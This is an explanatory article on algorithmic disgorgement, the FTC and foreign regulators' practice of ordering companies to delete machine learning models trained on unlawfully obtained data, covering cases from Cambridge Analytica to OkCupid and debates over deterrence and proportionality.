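# Algorithmic disgorgement: ordering companies to delete AI models as a sanction

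## What the FTC's model deletion orders require

Model deletion is a legal remedy that forces a company to destroy a trained machine learning model, usually because the company built it with data it had obtained or used unlawfully. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement, algorithmic destruction or model destruction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and much of US privacy law, first ordered it in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. By January 2025 the FTC had included similar clauses in at least nine more orders. A model can be a company's most valuable asset, so the remedy can be compared to the "corporate death penalty", in which the state dissolves a company.

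### Why deleting the data leaves the model

A machine learning model is a program that gets its abilities from examples. To build one that reads handwritten digits, a developer runs many images of digits through a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Anyone who copies the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without paying to train it. In *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend cites estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

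A trained model can run without its training data, so a company that erases the data can still use, license or sell the model. Some of the data may also remain in the model's weights. Google researchers got ChatGPT to output more than 10,000 verbatim passages from its training data. The usual remedies for a data violation (a fine, deletion of the data, promises about future conduct) therefore let the company keep the model it built with the data.

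Disgorgement is a remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the profit from the wrong, even if the victim lost less than that. FTC officials borrowed the word for model deletion, though nobody receives the deleted model, and critics doubt that the analogy holds. A consent order is a binding order that a company accepts in a settlement. Usually, as in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) against the data broker Kochava, the company neither admits nor denies the allegations, and both sides give up the right to appeal. Nearly all model deletion clauses come from such settlements, so their wording is what the FTC could get companies to sign, and no judge has had to decide a dispute over it.

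### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

Cambridge Analytica wanted Facebook profiles to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertising. In 2014 Facebook stopped new apps from collecting data about their users' friends but let existing apps continue for a while. According to the FTC, the company went into business with Aleksandr Kogan, a developer who had one of the existing apps. Through it, the company obtained data on tens of millions of people, including users' friends who had never used the app. The FTC charged the company with deception because it had told users that it would not collect identifiable information.

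The FTC's *Final Order* of November 25, 2019 required the company to destroy the data and everything it had derived even partly from the data, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the order's effective date, with more time for anything the UK's data protection regulator was holding. It then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

The FTC's order against Cambridge Analytica, which every later order builds on, was in effect a default judgment against a defunct company, though Wilf-Townsend and other commentators treat it as a consent order. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*, it responded neither to the complaint nor to the motion for judgment. The Commission granted the motion unopposed, so nobody argued that the deletion clause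 was too broad. Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, did settle, and the FTC also required them to destroy the data and the algorithms derived from it. There is no public confirmation of which models, if any, they or the company deleted.

Everalbum was still operating, which makes its case more informative. The company ran Ever, a photo storage app, and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition, both for the app and for sale to businesses. The advocacy group EPIC (2021) summarizes the allegations. Everalbum said it would apply face recognition only if users switched the feature on, but only users in Illinois, Texas and Washington state had that choice. For everyone else, the feature was on automatically and they could not turn it off. The company also kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts.

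The order became final in May 2021 and contains three deletion duties. Everalbum had thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had ninety days to delete "face embeddings", the data it had derived from users' faces for recognition, unless the user had by then expressly consented. Within the same ninety days, it had to destroy any "Affected Work Product". Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* gives the definition as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of the Ever app.

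The last of these duties is broader than the one before it. A user who consented late could prevent the deletion of their own face embedding, but the definition of Affected Work Product has no exception for consent. Read literally, it covers a model trained only on the faces of people who had a real choice and said yes. Because it includes the words "in part", it also covers a model trained mostly on other data. This mattered because Everalbum had combined its users' faces with publicly available datasets.

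The public normally has to file a freedom of information request to see a compliance report, but the FTC agreed to publish Everalbum's after a privacy group asked, according to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. Everalbum had by then renamed itself Paravision, and its chief executive signed the report under penalty of perjury on May 5, 2022. (The law firm Mintz's newsletter *Algorithmic Disgorgement* misdates it to January 2022.) In the report's only sentence on deletion, the company says it had sent the FTC timely statements confirming that it had deleted everything the three duties covered. The report does not include the number of models, what they did or what they had cost.

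The rest of the report suggests that Paravision could survive the loss. It had shut down the Ever app in September 2020, months before the order became final. By 2022 it was selling face recognition to businesses and governments, and it reported training this technology exclusively on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers contractually required to obtain consent. It described the product as one of the highest ranked in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests, a US government benchmark. Mintz takes the report as showing that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms. That seems fair if one accepts the company's sworn word. But the company rebuilt, or had already rebuilt, a competitive product without the forbidden data, so the best-documented case of model deletion gives little idea of how the remedy affects a company that cannot do the same.

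### Kurbo and Rite Aid

The next order, in 2022, concerned a weight-loss app for children and teenagers. WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo faced charges under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to destroy any Affected Work Product. The order defined that term in almost the same words as Everalbum's order, but referred to the children's information instead of biometric data.

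The complaint did not allege that WW or Kurbo had trained a model on that information. There may have been no model to delete, and no public document shows what, if anything, the companies deleted. The clause is probably best read as a standard term, carried over from the Everalbum order to cover any model that might exist.

The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, differs because the FTC based it on how the company used face recognition, not on unlawful collection of the images. Rite Aid had bought the technology from vendors and run it in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC announced its action on December 19, 2023. According to Mintz, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent false matches, and that customers whom the system wrongly flagged faced increased surveillance, store bans and police reports. The FTC called this an unfair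 practice, the first time it had used its unfairness authority against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

The February 2024 court order nevertheless required Rite Aid to destroy the customer photos and videos it had used or collected for the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Rite Aid also had to instruct third parties that had received the material to delete it, which matters because a vendor may well hold the only copy of a model. But if a vendor had trained its recognition software on other people's faces and only run it on Rite Aid's customers, the software would not be "derived" from the customers' photos, and the clause would not cover it. Whether the faulty tool had to be deleted therefore depends on facts about its training that are not public. There is also no public account of what Rite Aid or its vendors destroyed.

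The FTC also put model deletion clauses into its orders against the educational technology company Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023, the antivirus company Avast and the location data broker X-Mode in 2024, and the data brokers Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in January 2025. The clauses are worded differently, and the differences could decide a case. Ring did not have to delete anything where deletion was "technically infeasible", and its clause covered only models developed from the "review and annotation" of customers' recordings. X-Mode's clause covered "Data Products", which include derived data as well as models.

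### When the FTC left models alone

The FTC does not have to seek model deletion, and in some of its largest cases it has not. In September 2019, less than three months before the Cambridge Analytica order, it settled with Google over YouTube's collection of children's data without parental consent. Google paid $170 million and kept its algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the fine was too small and would not reverse the increase in value of a predictive algorithm "trained by ill-gotten data". Facebook likewise kept its face recognition technology under its record $5 billion settlement that summer. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that Chopra had these two cases in mind when he later praised the Everalbum order as "an important course correction".

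The FTC did not always order model deletion after Everalbum. In 2023 it charged Amazon with keeping recordings of children's voices from its Alexa devices, using them to train voice recognition, and misleading parents about deletion. The facts look close to Everalbum's, because customers thought that recordings were gone and the company had a model trained on them. Yet the order let Amazon keep its existing models and provided only that, once Amazon had deleted recordings as the law required, it could not use them "for the creation or improvement" of a model. Some commentators count Alexa as a model deletion case, but Wilf-Townsend points out that limiting future training is different from ordering a company to delete a model.

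Amazon also owns Ring, whose order from the same summer does contain a deletion clause. The FTC has not published criteria that would explain the difference. It may ask for deletion when the model is cheap and forgo it when the model is central to a large business. The cases fit that pattern, but there are few of them, and settlement terms also depend on what each side could prove and was willing to trade.

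### The FTC's authority and the missing court ruling

No statute mentions model deletion. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and says little about remedies. The Commission can enforce Section 5 in its own administrative proceedings, as it did against Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, or go to a federal court under Section 13(b), which lets the court grant a permanent injunction after weighing the interests of the parties and the public. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) against the dating service OkCupid rests on Section 13(b). In children's privacy cases such as Kurbo's, COPPA adds civil penalties. Rebecca Slaughter, a commissioner when the first orders appeared, said the authority for model deletion comes from the Commission's general power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

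The obvious threat to this position is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). For years the FTC had used Section 13(b) to make companies pay back unlawful gains, but the Supreme Court held that the section authorizes injunctions, not retrospective monetary relief such as restitution or disgorgement. A remedy that its supporters call "algorithmic disgorgement" seems easy to challenge on the same grounds.

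Model deletion is probably not the kind of monetary relief that *AMG* bars under Section 13(b). The Court left forward-looking injunctions intact, and Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion is one because no money changes hands and the order prevents present and future use of the model. *AMG* also interprets only Section 13(b), so it does not directly affect orders that the Commission issues in its own proceedings. The FTC's rhetoric weakens its position. Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", which describes a backward-looking remedy, and a defendant would certainly quote him. But the defendant would still have to persuade a court that an order to stop using and destroy software is monetary relief, which seems hard to do.

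No court had ruled on the FTC's use of model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, because companies had settled and the FTC had never needed to defend the remedy before a judge. Its later settlements also avoided a contested ruling. A decision may come instead from litigation that does not involve the FTC. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles, relying on a provision of the Copyright Act that expressly permits courts to order the destruction of items used to make infringing copies. Texas also sought model deletion when it sued Meta under the state's biometric privacy law.

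The FTC's administrative route also suffered a setback in March 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated an order the agency had issued in-house against the software company Intuit. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) notes that the ruling does not obviously extend to negotiated settlements. But the ruling could weaken the FTC's threat to litigate in-house, which would give a company with a valuable model less reason to settle.

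### The record since 2025

The latest clear examples of an FTC model deletion clause are the Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla orders of January 2025, from the last days of the Biden administration. Under new leadership, the Commission appears to have lost interest in the remedy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador, who told a privacy conference that March that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained on the table. By August, Meador was one of only two sitting commissioners.

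The FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced the day he spoke, is the best test of the new approach, because an earlier Commission would very likely have treated the case like Everalbum. In 2014, contrary to its own privacy policy, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The order forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their data practices, but it requires no deletion or payment.

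The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, Clarifai told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on them, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. An Everalbum-style clause against OkCupid would not have covered these models, because OkCupid did not hold them. Covering them would have required something like the third-party provision in the Rite Aid order. The deletion came more than six years after a newspaper first reported the transfer. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, so they may have stopped being useful well before they were deleted.

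Other recent orders point the same way, with differing force:

- A $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney requires no deletion of any kind, whereas Kurbo's had required the deletion of models that nobody had alleged to exist.
- The FTC's order against Kochava, from May 2026, concerns location data, as X-Mode's did. Its definitions are long and detailed but do not mention models or algorithms.
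- An order against an education technology company, which Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports, makes the company delete unnecessary data. This was a case about a security breach, so a model clause would have been surprising under any Commission.

The FTC's August 2026 orders against Cox Media Group and two partner firms contain no deletion clause, but the firms had no unlawfully trained voice model to delete, so the omission is limited evidence of how the FTC treats such models. The firms had sold advertisers an "Active Listening" service that supposedly used AI to detect what people wanted to buy from conversations near their phones and smart speakers. In fact, they were reselling email lists from data brokers and used no voice data. According to PPC Land's provision-by-provision account, the final orders impose payments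 totaling $930,000, a ban on misrepresentation, and twenty years of reporting and record-keeping.

The FTC has also started to undo earlier AI orders. In December 2025 it set aside a consent order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing tool, from generating customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* connects the reversal to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order did not involve model deletion. A company still bound by a deletion clause could ask the FTC to set the clause aside, but this would be of little use if the company had already deleted its model.

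### Authorities outside the United States

Regulators abroad have taken up model deletion while the FTC has been moving away from it. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. Under the opinion, if a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data, a national regulator may order the developer to erase the dataset or the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The FTC's clauses do not include a proportionality condition.

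In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model for scoring customers of the payment service Kakao Pay. The commission found that Kakao Pay had passed the customers' data to Alipay without their consent, and that Alipay had used the data to build the model. It also fined Kakao Pay.

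## The case for making violators delete their models

The usual argument for model deletion is that a company should not profit from breaking the law. Supporters also argue that a model can go on harming people after the company has erased the data, and that ordering its deletion spares regulators from having to put a monetary value on privacy. The arguments about profit and harm don't always apply to the same model, since a model may be very valuable and harm nobody, or do serious harm while being worth little to its owner.

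### Taking away the benefit

Companies mostly collect data to build something with it. In the FTC's cases, as Wilf-Townsend points out, they wanted to sell advertising, develop product features or improve security. A company that has to delete only the data keeps the product it wanted. It loses material for training further models, but even that loss is partial, because an old model can help train a new one. Wilf-Townsend cites work on face analysis in which researchers trained a model on synthetic images, generated partly by models trained on real ones.

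FTC officials presented model deletion as an extension of what the agency already did. In a February 2021 speech, Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair, said that the FTC routinely recovered the money when consumers paid for a deceptively marketed product. She wanted to apply the same principle to companies that took data instead of money, making them give up both the data and the algorithms built with it. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Goland, 2023) describes this as a change from the FTC's earlier practice of letting violators keep such algorithms.

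There was also a more practical reason to order deletion, which was probably the most costly thing the FTC could demand of Everalbum. The FTC could not seek a penalty for a first offense of this kind because it had never turned its past decisions on deceptive data practices into a formal rule. In his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* on the case, Chopra (2021) wrote that the FTC should "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build through unlawful collection", but he also wanted penalties and complained that Everalbum paid none.

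Academic supporters put more weight on deterring other companies. Hutson and Winters, in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), argue that the threat of deletion would discourage indiscriminate data collection and give businesses a reason to track where their training data came from. The law professor Tiffany Li, in a 2022 article that Wilf-Townsend quotes, would give individuals a legal right to model deletion. She accepts that this would make compliance more expensive, but thinks the added risk would make companies more careful.

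### A worked example of deterrence

Suppose a company can build a model worth $100 million by using data unlawfully, with a 50% chance that a regulator catches it and fines it $5 million. This example ignores the cost of developing the model.

| Remedy | Gain if not caught | Gain if caught | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | $100 million | $95 million | $97.5 million |
| Fine and model deletion | $100 million | –$5 million | $47.5 million |

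Model deletion cuts the expected gain roughly in half but leaves it well above zero. A company that cared only about money, and could not build the model lawfully, would still break the law. With a $5 million fine, the violation would remain profitable unless the chance of detection were above about 95%.

But many companies do have a lawful alternative, such as buying licenses or asking for consent, and for them deletion is a stronger deterrent than the $47.5 million suggests. Suppose the company could build an equally good model lawfully by spending more on data. If the only penalty is the fine, breaking the law is the better bet whenever lawful data would cost more than an extra $2.5 million. Deletion raises that threshold to $52.5 million. The remedy should therefore matter most to companies for which compliance is expensive but affordable.

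The table overstates the effect of deletion in one respect because it assumes that a company that is caught loses the model's entire value. If the company had already earned $60 million from the model, deletion would take only the remaining $40 million, and the expected gain from violating would be $77.5 million. Deletion can come years later, as when Clarifai deleted the models it had trained on OkCupid photos about twelve years after receiving the photos.

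### Why deleting the source files may not be enough

The most developed recent version of the benefit argument comes from copyright law. In *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that nothing a developer does to a model after training can undo unlawful training. They mainly dispute an assumption they call "output equivalence," which holds that if a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the disputed data, the law should treat the two alike. They grant, for the sake of argument, that output filters and machine unlearning (methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model) can make the outputs match perfectly. They argue that the developer is still liable because it made unlawful copies when it collected the data and trained on it.

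Utsunomiya and colleagues then ask what the developer gained. It saved money by not licensing or curating the data. It also saved time, because good data makes training faster and gets the product to market sooner. Trade secret law already deals with a similar problem. In *Integrated Cash Management Services v. Digital Transactions* (1990), a US appeals court accepted that an injunction can cancel the "head start" a company got from misusing trade secrets. Deleting the source files after training does not cancel an AI developer's head start, because the model retains what it learned from them. If the developer can lose only the files, it risks only something it has finished using. Utsunomiya and colleagues conclude that the remedy sometimes has to include deleting the model.

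This reasoning seems right about source files, but the step from there to model deletion depends on several assumptions:

- Unauthorized training is unlawful. Utsunomiya and colleagues adopt this as their starting point for copyright and argue that fair use, the main US defense, fails because generative models compete with the works they learn from. Courts have not settled the question. The 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which they cite against the use of pirated books, also held that training on books was fair use. They do offer contract and unfair competition as other grounds for liability, and the FTC's cases rest on deception and unfairness, so the assumption matters less there.
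- The expected penalty is lower than the cost of licensing. They state this as a condition ("if") and do not estimate how often it holds.
- The disputed data contributed much of the model's value. They cite research suggesting that performance depends heavily on a small amount of high-quality data, such as professional journalism and curated books. That helps a newspaper's claim more than it helps someone whose photo was one of millions, which is where the dispute over proportionality begins.

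Supporters also cite the Everalbum order as a precedent for requiring model deletion, but it was a settlement, not a court ruling. Deletion also does not fully cancel a company's head start, because the company keeps the revenue, customers and experience it gained while the model was running. Taking those away would also require a payment.

They advise developers to save copies of a model throughout training. If some data later turns out to be unlawful, developers can return to the last copy made before the model was trained on it and retrain from there, which is less drastic than deleting everything.

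### Harm that continues after the data is gone

Li calls the lasting imprint that training data leaves in a model an "algorithmic shadow", and Wilf-Townsend distinguishes two kinds of harm that can follow from it.

A model can disclose private information by repeating parts of its training data, which can include names and addresses. The experimental evidence for this is strong, since Google researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT, a commercial product. But the amount a model memorizes varies, and a small model that scores customers for advertising may be unable to output anyone's record. Belkadi and Jasserand's *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint* says only that "some models" may contain traces of training data, and it raises the possibility of a more fine-grained legal assessment. The argument for deletion is strongest where a regulator can show that a model reproduces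 private data, because leaving that model in use comes close to leaving the data in use.

The other harm is that a model can infer private facts about people who never disclosed them. A model trained on people whose health status is known can learn which purchases or browsing habits tend to go with an illness, and a company can then apply it to someone whose data was never used in training. Genetic data is an especially clear case because relatives share so much of it. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) argues that AI shifts the privacy concern from unauthorized access to continuing prediction about individuals and their relatives, which a right to have records erased does little to address.

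It is less clear that deleting models solves this second problem. The prediction itself hurts people, and a company can often make much the same prediction with a new model trained on lawful data. Paravision, for example, went on selling face recognition without the forbidden models. The deletion gave a remedy to people who objected to the deception, but very little to those who objected to being identified by a camera. Chopra's statement contains both objections, since he also called face recognition "fundamentally flawed" and supported moratoria on its use. Only restricting the use of face recognition would address the second objection.

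### Avoiding a price for privacy

A regulator has to estimate a company's gain to set a fine that takes it away, and a court has to estimate victims' losses to compensate them. Both estimates are hard to make in privacy cases. When a retailer sells customer data in breach of its own terms, each customer may have lost something real, but courts are often unwilling to put a dollar figure on it. Wilf-Townsend uses the FTC's YouTube settlement, and Chopra's dissent from it, to show how fines can go wrong.

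If the model represents what the company gained, the regulator can order its deletion without calculating the model's value. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, supporters have mostly praised the remedy for similar reasons, since privacy law struggles to identify, quantify and deter harm.

US criminal courts use a similar shortcut when the police find evidence through an illegal search. They usually exclude that evidence from the trial, along with any further evidence it led to. Lee (2025) compares this rule to model deletion in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*. The court does not have to put a value on the suspect's lost privacy or hold a separate trial on damages. As with model deletion, the wrongdoer loses something that nobody else receives.

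Wilf-Townsend sees an even larger advantage in private lawsuits. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, which many privacy plaintiffs cannot do for past harm. A request to delete a model concerns ongoing harm, which can make it easier to get into court. The plaintiff can also point to what the defendant gained instead of proving a financial loss.

Model deletion spares the regulator from putting a price on the company's gain, but someone still has to establish which models the company developed with the data, who has copies, and whether the company deleted them. Rite Aid's order shows how hard this can be, because it is unclear whether the clause covered the faulty system at all. Deletion is also a good substitute for calculating the gain only if the model represents that gain. If the unlawful data added almost nothing to a valuable model, the company may lose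 far more than it gained from the data.

### Could a large fine do the same job?

A regulator could instead impose a larger fine. In the example above, a $105 million fine without deletion leaves the same expected gain, $47.5 million, as a $5 million fine with deletion. A fine can also take more from the company than deletion can. At a 50% chance of detection, a $200 million fine would remove the expected gain entirely while leaving the model available to its users. Wilf-Townsend accepts that, in principle, a large enough fine deters as well as model deletion does.

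He answers, first, that nothing in existing law makes fines or damages likely to reach that level. Chopra's complaint about Everalbum supports him, since no fine was available in that case. Second, the regulator would need to know that the model was worth about $100 million, which raises the pricing problem again, and a start-up whose only valuable asset is the model may be unable to pay.

His other answer is that a fine for past conduct leaves the model in use. Once the company has paid, deleting the model would not recover the money, so the company will keep running it as long as that is profitable. If the model is still exposing people's data, even an enormous fine does not stop the exposure. This seems to me the better answer, but it assumes, as Wilf-Townsend's wording allows, that using the model does not lead to further fines. A regulator with the power to charge the company for each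 day of use, or to forbid the use, could stop the harm without requiring deletion. Whether such an order would be as secure as deletion depends on whether the regulator could detect a breach.

### Evidence from company behavior

A model survives the deletion of its data, and experiments have shown that some models memorize. But the claim that deleting models deters violations rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. In the passages that Wilf-Townsend quotes, Li writes that the remedy "could" increase deterrence, and Hutson and Winters write that it "would" deter harmful AI. These are predictions rather than measurements of what companies did. Lee notes that legal scholars have doubted how much disgorgement deters even in older areas of law.

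A good test would compare how companies handled training data before and after they learned of the orders, but it would be hard to run. There have been only about ten orders, mostly against companies that were not leading AI developers, and over the same years new privacy laws and copyright suits gave companies other reasons to be careful.

Paravision said under oath that it had changed how it obtained its training images. But the FTC's order also required consent for face recognition, so the change cannot be credited to the deletion clause alone. When the FTC finalized the order in May 2021, Paravision said it had already deleted the data and the algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*.

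The clearest sign that legal risk affected Everalbum's behavior predates the FTC's order. Chopra pointed out that the three states where the company gave users a choice about face recognition all had laws on biometric data, so it seems to have responded to the law where it expected consequences. Those consequences were mainly financial, so this is better evidence for penalties than for model deletion.

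## The case for limiting model deletion

Model deletion deters because a company can lose its whole model, even if the unlawful data contributed little to it. Wilf-Townsend objects mainly to this feature. He supports the remedy in some cases, but thinks the FTC's wording would lead to grossly disproportionate results for the large models AI companies now build.

### One unlawful item, the whole model

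The FTC's clauses cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with the data at issue. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. The company must delete the model however little of the training data was unlawful, whether or not the company knew, and whatever the model is worth. Under this rule, a single unlawfully used 500-word blog post would be enough to require OpenAI to delete its main models.

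He calculates Shakespeare's share of the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The complete works contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would account for about one token in eleven million. If every token had contributed equally, Shakespeare's share of the estimated $78 million training cost would be about seven dollars.

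Wilf-Townsend accepts that a small amount of good data can improve a model more than its volume suggests. But GPT-4 could presumably write code or translate documents about as well if it had not been trained on *Hamlet*. If using Shakespeare's works had been unlawful (they are in the public domain), deleting GPT-4 would take far more from OpenAI than the company gained by using them.

Disgorgement law has a safeguard against this. A wrongdoer normally gives up the net profit "attributable to the underlying wrong", and the claimant must offer evidence for at least a reasonable approximation of that profit. The FTC's clauses require no such evidence. The agency could reply that "disgorgement" is only a label and that its authority comes from its power to seek injunctions. Wilf-Townsend answers that the officials' justification, that a company shouldn't profit from breaking the law, still presupposes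 some connection between the violation and the profit.

He also worries that if a developer can lose its main asset over one stray document, investing in a large model may not make sense even when the model would benefit society. He concedes that penalties can reasonably exceed the harm when many violators escape detection, but thinks they should still bear some relation to it. He doesn't think the FTC's deletion orders have been disproportionate so far, since the models in its cases were probably specialized tools that depended heavily on the unlawful data.

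### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges start by considering the model's value and roughly how much of that value came from the unlawful data. A rough estimate is often enough. Nobody can calculate how much value John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* might have added to GPT-4, but it clearly isn't a large part of the total. The contribution is harder to assess in fine-tuning, where a company trains an existing general model further on specialized data. That data may be a tiny fraction of everything the model learned from and still be the reason customers pay for the model.

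If the unlawful data accounts for most of the model's value, deletion is likely to be appropriate and the judge may not need to go further. Even then, Wilf-Townsend wants regulators to take more care than private plaintiffs. A plaintiff who wins a deletion order can agree not to enforce it in return for payment, so a model that is worth more than the harm it does will probably be kept. But the FTC can't comfortably sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation.

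If the unlawful data accounts for only a small part of the value, the judge should ask how culpable the company was. Knowing or repeated violations can justify a penalty that would otherwise be excessive. One of his examples is Amazon. According to the FTC, Amazon discovered several times that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data and didn't fix the problem each time. The FTC let Amazon keep its Alexa models, so it may have asked for less than this test would allow. A developer that bought a dataset in good faith, after reasonable checks, has a strong argument for keeping its model.

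The judge should then compare the hardship to each side, a test Wilf-Townsend borrows from property law. If a landowner's building extends over the boundary, the neighbor can normally insist on its removal. But courts usually award money instead if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder didn't know the building crossed the boundary. A model is in a similar position if the unlawful data was a minor part of the training set, the developer had no reason to suspect it, retraining would be very expensive, and keeping the model would do the plaintiff little harm.

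The analogy fails if the model keeps disclosing someone's private information and only deletion will stop it. Wilf-Townsend would then consider deletion even if the developer was innocent and the unlawful share was small. He would also weigh the interests of those outside the case, such as businesses that rely on the model or the many other writers whose work the developer used. Those writers' combined loss could be large even if each lost little.

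Finally, the judge should look for a less destructive order that would still work, because an injunction should be no broader than the violation requires. The table applies the four questions to Everalbum and a hypothetical large language model.

| Question | Everalbum | Language model with a small unlawful share |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the value came from the unlawful data? | Probably most of it, since the other datasets were public | Probably little, unless the data gives the model a valuable special ability |
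| How culpable was the company? | Very, on the FTC's account, because it misdescribed its own app | Little if it bought the data in good faith, very if it knew the data was unlawful |
| Who would suffer more? | The company loses a specialized product | The developer may lose an investment of many millions, and its customers a tool they rely on |
| Would something milder work? | Hardly, since users objected to the training itself | Often, through filters, damages or a license fee |
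| Likely result | Delete the model | Keep it, unless the violation was knowing or serious harm would continue |

Everalbum is a less clear case than it looks because the company later sold a competitive product trained without the forbidden photos. The photos may have saved the company time and money without being essential. A court that measured the gain by the cost of lawful replacements could arrive at a figure far below the model's value. Wilf-Townsend's question about how much value "is derived from" the data allows either measure, and the choice between them could decide a case.

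### Copyright suits and the threat of deletion

The FTC can decide not to ask for deletion when it would be excessive. Private plaintiffs have no reason to show the same restraint, so Wilf-Townsend expects excessive deletion to become a worse problem as copyright owners begin asking for it.

Their main legal basis is section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, which lets a court, as part of a final judgment, "order the destruction" of infringing copies and of "other articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. Congress had printing plates, molds and film negatives in mind, but Wilf-Townsend thinks the provision plausibly covers a model that can output a protected text nearly word for word.

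The word "may" gives the judge a choice. Courts deciding whether to order destruction apply the usual test for permanent injunctions, which the Supreme Court set out in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case. They consider whether the plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, and whether the balance of hardships and the public interest favor an injunction. These factors overlap heavily with Wilf-Townsend's test, so a court could adopt much of it without new legislation.

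But a plaintiff can use the threat of deletion long before a judge applies any test. Suppose someone is owed $1 million in damages and has a 1% chance of getting an order to destroy a model worth $10 billion. The developer's expected loss from that order is $100 million, so it may settle for many times the plaintiff's actual loss, a problem economists call hold-up. Wilf-Townsend accepts such leverage when most of the model's value comes from violating that plaintiff's rights, but otherwise the developer is in effect paying just to stay in business.

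It's debatable whether destroying OpenAI's models, as the *New York Times* requested in its lawsuit, would be disproportionate. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, an early version of his article, Wilf-Townsend (2024) wrote that it likely would be. In the published version, he is more cautious, saying that deletion might be justified if OpenAI had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data.

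A rough calculation supports his earlier view, at least by volume. The publishers suing OpenAI claim rights in 10.8 million works. If the works average 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.08% of GPT-4's reported training data. Their share of the data's value could be considerably higher, because developers may train on good data more than once and because, as Utsunomiya and colleagues argue, professional journalism may be worth much more per word than ordinary web text.

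*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported in early November that the judge had yet to rule on whether training on the articles was fair use. If it was, the demand to destroy the models because of that training would lose most of its basis. *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the Justice Department told the court the public benefits of training language models "far outweigh any competitive harm." The department was writing about fair use, but OpenAI could make the same point about the public interest if the court ever considered an injunction.

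An article in Local News Matters calls it "extremely unlikely" that any court would order ChatGPT destroyed, since OpenAI could retrain its models without the articles or add safeguards instead. The largest settlement so far, Anthropic's $1.5 billion agreement with authors whose books it had copied, which a judge approved in July 2026, is consistent with this. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *deletion is not infringement* (2025) notes that the authors' lawyers presented Anthropic's promise to destroy the pirated files as a victory. The promise didn't cover the models, but the judge had already held that training on the books was fair use, so the authors had little basis for demanding more. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a plaintiff could get after winning on that point.

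### Models that do harm in use

The copyright suits, like most of the FTC's cases, concern how a company got its training data. Christina Lee argues that regulators have also begun to use deletion for a different kind of wrong. In her summary for the Future of Privacy Forum's *Digital Digest*, she writes that it has become "a remedy many turn to for all things algorithmic." Her full article was still forthcoming in the *UC Irvine Law Review* in August 2026, but Margot Kaminski describes its argument in detail in Jotwell.

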